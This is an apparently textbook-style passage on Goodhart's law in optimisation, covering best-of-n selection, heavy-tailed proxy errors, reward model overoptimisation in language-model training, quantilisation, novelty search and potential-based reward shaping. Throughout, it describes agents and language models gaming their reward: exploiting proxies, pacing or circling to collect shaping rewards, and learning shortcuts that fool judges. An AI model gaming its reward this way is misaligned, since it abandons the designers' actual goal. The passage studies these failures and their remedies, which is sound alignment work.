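Whether a search exploits a hackable proxy depends partly on how strongly it selects. Keeping the best of a million candidates strains a proxy far more than keeping the better of two. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. It comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, and it doesn't quantify the effect. A simple model does, and also shows that the effect can range from a harmless loss of correlation to a collapse of the goal.

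### The best of n candidates

Write a candidate's score as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is how well the candidate does what the designer intended and $\xi$ is error, which may come from noise in the test or from a badly chosen measure. Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then follow a bell curve too, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The search draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

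The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Half of that is error. Goal and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so a high score is no more likely to come from one than from the other. If their spreads differ, each contributes in proportion to its variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\; m$$

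Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded instead of normally distributed.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected goal | Expected goal with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
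| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the search grows, the winner's proxy score overstates its performance on the intended goal by a wider margin, but its expected performance on that goal still improves. At every search size, selecting on the proxy achieves about 71% of what selecting on a perfect measure would.

The correlation between score and goal falls from 0.71 over all candidates to about 0.25 among the top thousandth by score. Those top candidates have nearly the same score, so most of the remaining difference in how well they meet the goal is unrelated to it. Someone who looked only at them might conclude that the score was useless, even though it was used to find them.

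### A rare exploit

Now suppose that honest candidates score exactly what they are worth, but that 1 candidate in 100 carries an exploit that outscores every honest one. The winner is an exploiter unless all $n$ candidates are honest, so the probability of ending up with an exploiter is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is about 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000.

Suppose the goal values of honest candidates follow the standard normal distribution and an exploiter's goal value is 0, the same as the average honest candidate's. The winner's expected goal value is then the average maximum of $n$ normal draws, multiplied by the probability that no candidate is an exploiter. It is 1.4 for 10 candidates, peaks at about 1.5 near 23, drops to 0.9 for 100 and is almost 0 for 1,000. If exploiters did actual damage, the expected value would end up lower than with a single candidate.

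A designer who tests this proxy with ten candidates will usually see a good result and may reasonably conclude that the score works. But a search over a thousand candidates using the same score will almost always select the exploit.

Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which Gao and colleagues summarise, distinguishes four variants of Goodhart's law. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in the table above. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes behaviour out of the range in which score and goal rose together. For example, a reward model that learned from ordinary answers that longer is better keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In *causal* Goodhart, the score responds to a feature that shares a cause with the goal but doesn't produce it. If informative answers merely tend to be long, padding an answer raises its score without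 making it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. The rare exploit is closest to the extremal variant, or to the adversarial one if the candidate acts on the evaluator itself.

### Heavy tails

How bad regressional Goodhart gets depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare extremely fast under a normal distribution but remain much more common under a *power law*, where the density falls like $x^{-\beta}$. A power law is therefore said to have a heavy tail.

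The most likely way to reach a high score depends on how heavy the tails are. If goal and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 made up of 5 and 5 has a density proportional to $e^{-25}$, while a goal of 0 with an error of 10 has a density proportional to $e^{-50}$, so the even split is $e^{25}$ times more likely. If both instead follow a power law with $\beta = 4$, starting at 1, the even split has a density proportional to $5^{-8}$, while a goal of 1 with an error of 9 has a density proportional to $9^{-4}$, which is about 60 times larger. With power laws, high scores tend to come from one very large component, which is usually the error if the error has the heavier tail.

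El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several combinations of distributions. They keep goal and error independent, select the top fraction $\alpha$ of candidates by score, and let $\alpha$ shrink. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define three regimes by what then happens to the expected goal:

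- *Benign*: the correlation between score and goal fades to zero, but the expected goal still climbs to its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the expected goal goes to its minimum.

The table of normal draws above is a benign case. For a weak case, suppose the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that once an error has passed a threshold, its expected excess over that threshold is the same whatever the threshold is. Past a certain point, raising the selection threshold therefore doesn't change the mix of goal values among those selected, and the expected goal levels off.

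If the error follows a power law instead, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate as the threshold increases. With $\beta = 3.5$ and a threshold of 10, a candidate with goal 1 is about 1.3 times as likely to qualify as a candidate with goal 0, because it needs an error of only 9. At a threshold of 100 it is only 1.03 times as likely, because the goal is too small a part of the score to make much difference. Among candidates who qualify at the threshold of 10, goal and score are negatively correlated, because the expected amount by which a power-law error exceeds a cutoff grows with the cutoff. Qualifying candidates with goal 0 have an expected score of 16.7, compared with 16.0 for those with goal 1.

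The two papers label this case differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it strong because the correlation turns negative, but it is weak under the later definition because the expected goal returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

A heavy tail does no harm if it belongs to the goal. When both components follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1, so the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran numerical computations with log-normal errors, in which the goal rose, fell and rose again. They couldn't prove the effect, and they warn that the computations may be unreliable.)

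### When goal and error depend on each other

It is convenient to assume that a proxy's errors are independent of candidates' true worth, but this is often false. In the exploit example, the large errors all belonged to mediocre candidates. The errors in that example also had no heavy tail, since an exploit's score can be a fixed number just above the best legitimate score, yet performance on the intended goal still collapsed.

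Majka and El-Mhamdi first let goal and error be jointly normal with covariance $c$. As the threshold $m$ rises, the expected goal grows like

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2c}\; m$$

provided that the goal varies more than the error. The correlation still fades to zero, so the regime stays benign. The proviso matters. If the goal's variance is 1, the error's is 4 and $c$ is −1.5, the coefficient is −¼, and every extra point of score costs a quarter-point of goal. But the numerator is also the covariance between score and goal over all candidates, so such a score pointed the wrong way from the beginning. Under joint normality a proxy that starts out helpful stays helpful, however strong the dependence.

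The result is different in the second case, where the error is heavy-tailed. The goal is exponentially distributed, and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. The expected goal then shrinks towards 0, its minimum, roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ is the exponent of the error's power law. A larger $b$ means a lighter tail but a faster collapse, because the two quantities are coupled so that, with a lighter tail, a very large error occurs only when the goal is very close to zero. Tail thickness alone therefore doesn't determine how quickly the expected goal falls.

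El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse example, in which the score's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so ordinary checks of bias and spread would not reveal a problem. Only the error's tail changes, growing heavier as the goal gets worse, and this causes selection on the score to drive the expected value of the goal to minus infinity.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, given these theorems, developers need a principled limit on optimisation. A designer would need the true goal in mathematical form to know the tail of the error, and nobody has that for a general-purpose AI system. They conclude that the turning point can't be located in advance and that the strong regime is a plausible default. Their point about the tail is hard to dispute, but the claim about the default is a judgement, because the theorems cover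 a handful of distributions and don't establish which of them resembles a real proxy. A designer who can't predict the turning point may still be able to detect it by measuring the goal directly from time to time, which is useful if the damage up to then is reversible.

### Running into a wall

The searches described so far pick from a fixed pool, but reinforcement learning changes a policy step by step, and the true return can rise and then fall even when the score has no noise. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this using the geometric picture behind Skalse and colleagues' theorem, in which policies are points in the space of visit counts and returns are tilted planes. The achievable points fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies.

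An idealised learner moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If it starts inside the solid, and the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, the true return must rise at first. Eventually the learner reaches a face that blocks its path, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction can be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, in which case the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising, but more slowly.

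A two-dimensional version shows the mechanism. Let $x$ be the number of deliveries a courier robot makes and $y$ the care it takes, both relative to where it started. The proxy counts only $x$, and the true return is $x + y$. The robot's time and battery impose the limit $x + y/2 \le 1.5$, and its care can't fall below −1. From (0, 0) the robot increases deliveries without reducing care until it reaches (1.5, 0), and both returns rise to 1.5. Up to this point, ignoring care does no harm because the robot has time and battery to spare. After that, each further delivery reduces care by two units. The robot ends at (2, −1), where the proxy return is 2 and the true return has dropped to 1.

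Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return rises and then drops as a policy is optimised more strongly for a proxy. They generated small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, random transition tables and trees. For each, they drew a true reward and another reward at random, then blended the two to produce ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They trained policies at a range of optimisation strengths, which gave 30,400 data points. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments.

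That figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because the researchers drew the rewards at random and the percentage depends on how far from the true reward they let the proxies go. It also counts any drop, however small. But it does show that the rise and fall can occur without a contrived reward. In about four-fifths of their cases, the proxy was wrong but didn't produce this pattern.

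### Stopping early

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer can't identify the true reward but is confident that it points within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. At each step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$, compare the gain in proxy return with the distance moved in visit counts $\eta$, and stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

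where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector, ignoring any part that no policy can affect. The left-hand side is the steepness of the climb. If it falls below the right-hand side, the learner has turned so far from the proxy's own direction that at least one reward within the angle $\theta$ would now be falling.

For the courier, the proxy and the true reward are 45 degrees apart, so the threshold is 0.71. The open stretch has a steepness of 1, which is above the threshold. Along the wall, the robot gains half a delivery over a distance of 1.12, a steepness of 0.45. This is below the threshold, so the rule stops the robot at the wall, with a true return of 1.5.

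The rule guards against the worst reward in the permitted range, which may not be the actual one. If the true return had been $x + 0.1y$, sliding along the wall would have raised it from 1.5 to 1.9, and stopping would have missed that gain. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. The loss was smaller when $\theta$ was small. A designer also has to estimate visit counts, which takes a lot of computation in large environments, and has to get $\theta$ right. If the true reward lies outside the angle, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule.

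### Overoptimisation curves for reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained against the reward model's score. Measuring the decline directly would take very many human judgements, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised the answers of GPT-3 series language models against those proxies, either by keeping the best of $n$ answers or by reinforcement learning.

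They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as its square root, the fitted curves for the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

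with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero about 2.7 times further out. Gao and colleagues chose these forms because they fitted, not from a theory, but the best-of-$n$ form passed a fair test. They settled on it with data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

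The goal-plus-error model explains part of the gold score curve's shape. The average maximum of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, which is close to $\sqrt{2}\,d$, so with normal errors the gold score would rise linearly with $d$. Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ this way, and attribute the gap between its slope and the proxy score's steeper slope to regressional Goodhart. Because independent normal errors can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues explain the $\beta$ term mainly by extremal Goodhart, in which answers drift away from anything the reward model saw in training. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial Goodhart and warned against extrapolating the curves to systems capable of it.

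Two other results limit how the curves can be used. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-$n$ for the same change in score, so KL can't serve as a common scale of selection pressure for different methods. And a penalty on KL, which developers often add to restrain training, acted like stopping early: it did not improve the gold score available at any given distance. (They had seen signs that this finding was sensitive to training settings.)

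The curves have also fitted results in some later settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The decline still occurred, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

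The 2022 experiments left the effect of data unclear. More comparisons gave better gold scores and less decline, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true values of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that no policy within a KL budget $K$ that learns from $M$ comparisons ($M$ is a count here, not a score) can gain more than

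$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. The data limit has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and a policy knows nothing about the others, so it can't beat the best of $2M$ normal draws. If the formula is right, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and raising the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The peak score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by a factor of only 1.4 over that 500-fold increase. For the smallest proxy, however, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the preference labels were noisy. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled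 answers, without training a policy.

The theorem also doesn't explain the fall. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true value given the comparisons, and maximising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true value. The proof therefore gives an upper limit, and the decline must come from how a trained reward model differs from that ideal proxy.

The eventual decline is not guaranteed. Most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed none, and best-of-$n$ with independent normal errors never produces one. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey therefore goes too far when it calls the decline a structural guarantee for any score that is a compressed version of what people want. The survey also describes useful follow-up work on remedies. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues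 had predicted diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, $k$ rounds add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps about seven times as much as going from ten to eleven. In another study in the survey, reward models that wrote out their reasoning before scoring did better on validation tests than models that only gave an answer, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when a policy was trained against them.

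### Sampling from the top instead of taking the maximum

If the danger lies in the very highest scores, one remedy is to avoid maximising the score. *Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of behaviour that the designer considers reasonably safe. It ranks behaviour by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks at random from that fraction.

Any behaviour that has probability $p$ under the base distribution has probability at most $p/q$ after quantilisation. In the exploit example, exploiters make up 1% of candidates and therefore 10% of the top tenth, so a quantiliser with $q = 10\%$ picks an exploiter with probability 10%, whether the pool holds a thousand candidates or a million. Its expected goal value is about 1.6, compared with practically 0 for the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000.

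Best-of-$n$ offers similar protection if $n$ is small, because it multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most $n$. The best of ten candidates is an exploiter with probability 9.6%, nearly the same as for a quantiliser drawing from the top tenth. Unlike the best-of-$n$ bound, the quantiliser's bound doesn't weaken as the search gets larger.

The bound gives no useful guarantee if the base distribution already contains much bad behaviour. Even if an exploit is rare, raising its probability from 1% to 10% is unacceptable when it is catastrophic. The remedy also gives worse results when the proxy is sound. In the example with independent normal errors, a random pick from the top tenth has an expected goal value of 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

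Choosing $q$, like locating the turning point, is difficult because it depends on the tail of the error distribution, which the designer usually can't see. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, based on the correlation between score and goal over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, it can be counterproductive to select more strictly than roughly the top half. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, they estimate that the same correlation of 0.99 keeps the score informative down to about the top 1 in 50 billion.

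Repeated selection weakens the guarantee further. A genetic algorithm that breeds at random from the top tenth of its population is a quantiliser for one generation. If offspring inherit the exploit, exploiters go from 1% of the population to 10% in the next generation, where they fill the entire top tenth. Every parent chosen in the second round is then an exploiter, even though each round on its own stayed within the bound.

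## Sparse scores and the hints added to them

A search can fail because its proxy scores the wrong candidates highest, or because every candidate gets the same score. A *sparse score*, such as a single point for reaching the goal, stays at zero or another constant for almost all behaviour and changes only on rare success. It may match the designer's aim exactly and still leave the search with no way to begin. Designers usually respond by adding smaller rewards for signs of progress, and each of these is a new proxy.

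### The blind start

Suppose the corridor has no time limit and the robot moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches either the goal or the pit at cell −1. From any cell in between, its chance of reaching the goal first is the average of the chances from the two neighbouring cells. Since the chance is 0 at the pit and 1 at the goal, it must rise in equal steps from one to the other. With the goal at cell 5, there are six steps and the robot starts one step from the pit, so its chance is 1/6. With the goal at cell 99, its chance is 1/100.

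Suppose 30 such robots get one trial each. The chance that all 30 miss is 0.4% for the near goal and 74% for the far one (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). When all 30 miss, every score is zero. A genetic algorithm then picks parents at random, so its population drifts. Evolution strategies give every perturbation a weight of zero, because every copy's score equals the mean, and a policy gradient with no baseline multiplies each action's gradient by a return of zero, so neither method changes the policy.

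The chance of success depends on the search as well as the score. If the candidates are fixed tables with one entry per cell, only one table in 2⁹⁹ reaches cell 99, because a single "left" anywhere traps the robot or drops it in the pit. A robot that makes a new choice at each step can recover from a wrong move.

Even the first success is hard to learn from. Random walkers that reach cell 99 take 3,333 steps on average, 1,716 to the right and 1,617 to the left. With one undiscounted reward at the end, REINFORCE credits every step equally. The useful signal is the surplus of 99 moves to the right, an average of one per cell.

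### When getting closer is the wrong way to go

The obvious hint is distance to the goal. It works in the corridor, where a robot that ends up closer has more correct entries in its table, but it fails where the route to the goal first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such cases to a Chinese finger trap, which grips tighter the harder you pull and releases only after you push your fingers together.

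They call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the objective in a reasonable time. (Nobody is lying to anybody in this sense of the word. The score simply points the wrong way.)

Their test was a simulated robot in a maze, with six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. They evolved the robot's neural network with NEAT, an algorithm that starts from small networks and lets mutation add neurons and connections. The ordinary fitness function was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. On the "medium" map, dead ends led the robot close to the goal and trapped it there. On the "hard" map, the search had to pass through much lower-scoring behaviour before it could find anything better.

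Against this they set *novelty search*, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, among the current population and an archive of earlier novel behaviours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

A third group of runs assigned fitness at random. Each method had 40 runs per map and up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

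| Basis of selection | Medium map, runs solved | Hard map, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

The bottom row makes the experiment convincing. On the medium map, selecting for closeness was slow (56,334 evaluations on average, against 18,274 for novelty) but clearly better than having no guide. On the hard map, it was no better than choosing parents at random.

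Novelty search still depends on the designer's judgement, because someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, which is also what matters in a maze. Performance did not drop significantly when they instead recorded up to 200 points along the robot's path. But when they removed two outer walls from the hard map, novelty search solved it in only 5 runs out of 100, and search using the distance score solved it in 2. A robot could now reach a new position by heading into open space in a slightly different direction from the last one, without learning anything about the maze. The result resembles specification gaming, in that robots score highly without solving the maze, but it isn't quite the same because novelty was never meant to measure progress towards the goal.

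### How well the maze results have held up

In later experiments, the distance score has continued to do worse than novelty search, but novelty search has not matched its earlier near-perfect success rate. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022) replaced NEAT with a simple recurrent network and random changes to its weights. On the hard map, the distance score then failed in all 50 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 23. The paper's own method, which succeeded in 35, scattered small rewards ("sugars") around the maze at random and gave each one only to the first robot that collected it. On a still harder map, the distance score succeeded in no runs, novelty search in 14 and the sugar method in 24, but the difference between novelty search and the sugar method was not statistically significant.

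*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) used 60 randomly generated mazes as well as four hand-made ones, which partly answers the possible objection that the first mazes were built to defeat a distance score. Surprise search rewarded robots for departing from where the population was predicted to go next, based on recent generations. It solved the generated mazes most often and fastest, and both it and novelty search were significantly faster than search using the distance score.

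A more ambitious claim is that objectives in general hinder search. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, cite their earlier work on Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by picking the ones they like. Users had arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations. With that skull as the target, the same evolutionary algorithm failed to reproduce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. The two tasks are not equally hard, though, because the users would have been happy with many pictures and happened to find the skull, while the automated search had to produce that particular picture. Their maze experiment is better evidence for human guidance because the goal was the same for everyone. When a person picked out promising robots and let novelty search produce their descendants, the combination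 was three to four times as effective as novelty search alone.

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, instead blame combining all of a robot's rewards into one score. In their maze, a robot earns reward at each step for moving closer to the goal. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which is Lehman and Stanley's fitness function up to a constant. Boldi and colleagues divided the maze into regions and kept a separate total for each. They chose each parent by *lexicase selection*, which puts the regions in a random order, keeps only the robots that did best in the first, then the best of those in the second, and so on until one is left. A robot that moves away from the goal in one region can therefore still become a parent if it does well in a region that comes up early.

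The search solved the maze with 4, 16 or 64 regions but not with a single total. So the reward for approaching the goal contained enough information, and the search lost it by adding everything up. Boldi and colleagues' method also outperformed MAP-Elites, a standard method that archives the best candidate found for each type of behaviour, both in the maze and on the problem of moving a chess knight over every square of the board exactly once. They averaged over ten runs and did not compare their method with novelty search, so their title claims somewhat more than they tested. Still, it seems wrong to conclude from the original mazes that a search has to abandon its objective.

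### A hint becomes something to collect

In reinforcement learning, adding rewards for progress is called *reward shaping*. Suppose the corridor's designer keeps the usual limit of twenty steps and adds one point each time the robot enters cell 2, which is on the way to the goal. A robot that walks straight through collects 1 point, while one that steps back and forth between cells 1 and 2 collects 10, because it enters cell 2 on every even-numbered step.

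Making the goal worth more can get the robot to reach it, but may not stop the robot from pacing first. Among the fixed tables, walking straight to the goal scores highest once the goal is worth more than 9 points. But a policy that can count its steps scores even higher by pacing until step 16, which earns 8 points, and then reaching the goal on step 19. With no time limit or discounting, any loop that gains even slightly more points than it loses eventually outscores any fixed reward for finishing.

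In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

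### Charging for retreat

The repair is to charge for moving away exactly what moving closer pays. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked this out in general in 1999, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, goes through their proof. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which says how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

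$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding these extras up over an episode of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends of the episode are left.

Without discounting, a loop earns nothing in total because it ends at the same potential it started from. If the potential in the corridor is the cell number, each step to the right earns 1 and each step to the left loses 1, so each round trip between cells 1 and 2 adds up to 0. The cyclist would likewise lose on the far side of each circle whatever it earned on the near side.

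*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. Suppose a state has potential −10 and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot that stays there for ever earns −9 + 10 = 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10, which is $-\Phi(s_0)$. If potentials are bounded, every other policy that runs for ever from that state gets the same total, so the shaping rewards don't favour staying.

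The proof covers individual choices as well as whole episodes. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With the extra rewards it becomes $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in that state, the best action does not change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is just as close to optimal under the original one.

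Apart from rescaling the reward itself, the potential form is the only kind of hint based on single transitions that is safe in every environment. Any other kind changes the best policy in at least one environment, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), but it may be harmless in a particular one. In the corridor, for example, a bonus for only the first visit to cell 2 would be harmless, since every route to the goal passes through that cell.

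*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over at the end of the episode, and the robot's actions affect this term because they affect where it ends up. Suppose the designer of the corridor sets the potential to zero at the goal and the pit but forgets about the time limit. A robot that loiters and is in cell 4 when time runs out keeps 4 points. A robot that reaches the goal earns 4 points on the way, loses them on arrival, and is left with the 1 point for the goal. Loitering therefore scores higher unless the designer also subtracts the potential when time runs out.

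### What a harmless hint can still do

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the hint adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return of every episode that starts in $s_0$, whatever the robot does. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, with sparse rewards, all episodes that miss the goal therefore still have the same return. The hint doesn't help an evolutionary search that scores whole trials, because the 30 robots that failed to reach cell 99 are still tied.

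Shaping with a potential also helps REINFORCE little. From step $t$ onwards the shaped return is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline of the kind introduced earlier. It can reduce the noise in the update but doesn't change the expected direction.

The methods that benefit from the extra rewards are those that estimate the value of each action and revise the estimates at every step, without waiting for the end of the episode. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such methods, the extra rewards produce the same updates as starting from value estimates based on the potential. The hint therefore acts as a first guess about where to go, which speeds up learning if it is good and wastes effort on the wrong places if it is bad. The best policy stays the same either way. The ideal potential is the best return achievable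 from each state, but a designer who knew those returns would already have solved most of the task.

Designers who want more help than this have to give up some of the guarantee that hints leave the best policy unchanged. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* does so deliberately, leaving terminal potentials in place to speed up learning. Others have done so by accident. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers found in 2022 that a 2015 method for turning any reward into potential form could change the best policy. They proposed shrinking the hints during training until none remain. This restores the original reward by the end, but a learner that has stopped exploring may be slow to drop a habit it picked up earlier. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robotics projects have used direct shaping rewards, which have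 no such guarantee.

### Right answers by wrong routes

Language models trained on mathematics or programming often get a sparse score, one point if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests. Because of their earlier training, they don't start with random attempts, but they can still rarely succeed on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 responses has an 85% chance of containing no correct one. *DeepSeekMath* described a form of outcome supervision that compares each response with the others in its group, so a group with no correct responses produces no update.

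If exactly one of the 16 responses is right, every token in that response gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, whether it reached the answer through correct reasoning, two errors that cancelled out, or a guess.

Over many samples, however, an outcome reward does distinguish good methods from lucky ones. Suppose a model uses a sound method in 20% of its attempts, and the method always gives the right answer. In the other 80% it uses a shortcut that is right a quarter of the time. Half of its correct answers then come from the shortcut, and training reinforces each of them. But the average score is 0.4, and the sound method scores 0.6 above that while the shortcut averages 0.15 below it, so training moves the model towards the sound method.

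The result changes if the model still often makes mistakes with the sound method. If it carries the method out correctly only 20% of the time, the shortcut succeeds more often and training reinforces it, even though the sound method would do better with practice. The same happens if the shortcut works on all the training problems because of a feature that other problems lack, such as answers that are always small whole numbers. More samples don't help in either case, because the shortcut really does score better.

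Process rewards, which score the individual steps, can distinguish the two methods from the start. They can also reward a good opening in a response that later goes wrong, which provides a training signal even when no final answer is correct. However, the judge that scores the steps can be mistaken, as *VeriGate* warned. The judge is also a proxy, under the same selection pressure as the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

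Adding up step scores also brings back the problem of cell 2. Suppose a response splits one sound step into three, and each part still gets a normalised score of 0.5. Under *DeepSeekMath*'s process supervision, its first tokens then receive an advantage of 1.5 instead of 0.5, even though the reasoning has not improved.

Potential-based shaping would remove the extra reward for splitting one step into three. The potential would be the estimated chance that the response so far will lead to a correct answer, set to zero at the end, and each step's reward would be the change in potential. But this would also remove much of the reason for judging steps. The total reward for each response would again be its outcome reward minus a constant, so a lucky guess would earn as much as a sound derivation. Because this shaping cannot change which policy is best, it cannot correct an outcome score that ranks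 the wrong policy highest. To teach sound reasoning when shortcuts are also rewarded, the step rewards must be able to outweigh the outcome reward, but then the policy can also gain by exploiting errors in the step rewards.

### Are sparse scores safer?

If designers reward only success, an agent cannot collect reward by repeating a loop or reaching a badly chosen milestone. The pacing robot and the circling cyclist would both have earned nothing. These cases alone do not show that designers should avoid hints wherever they can.

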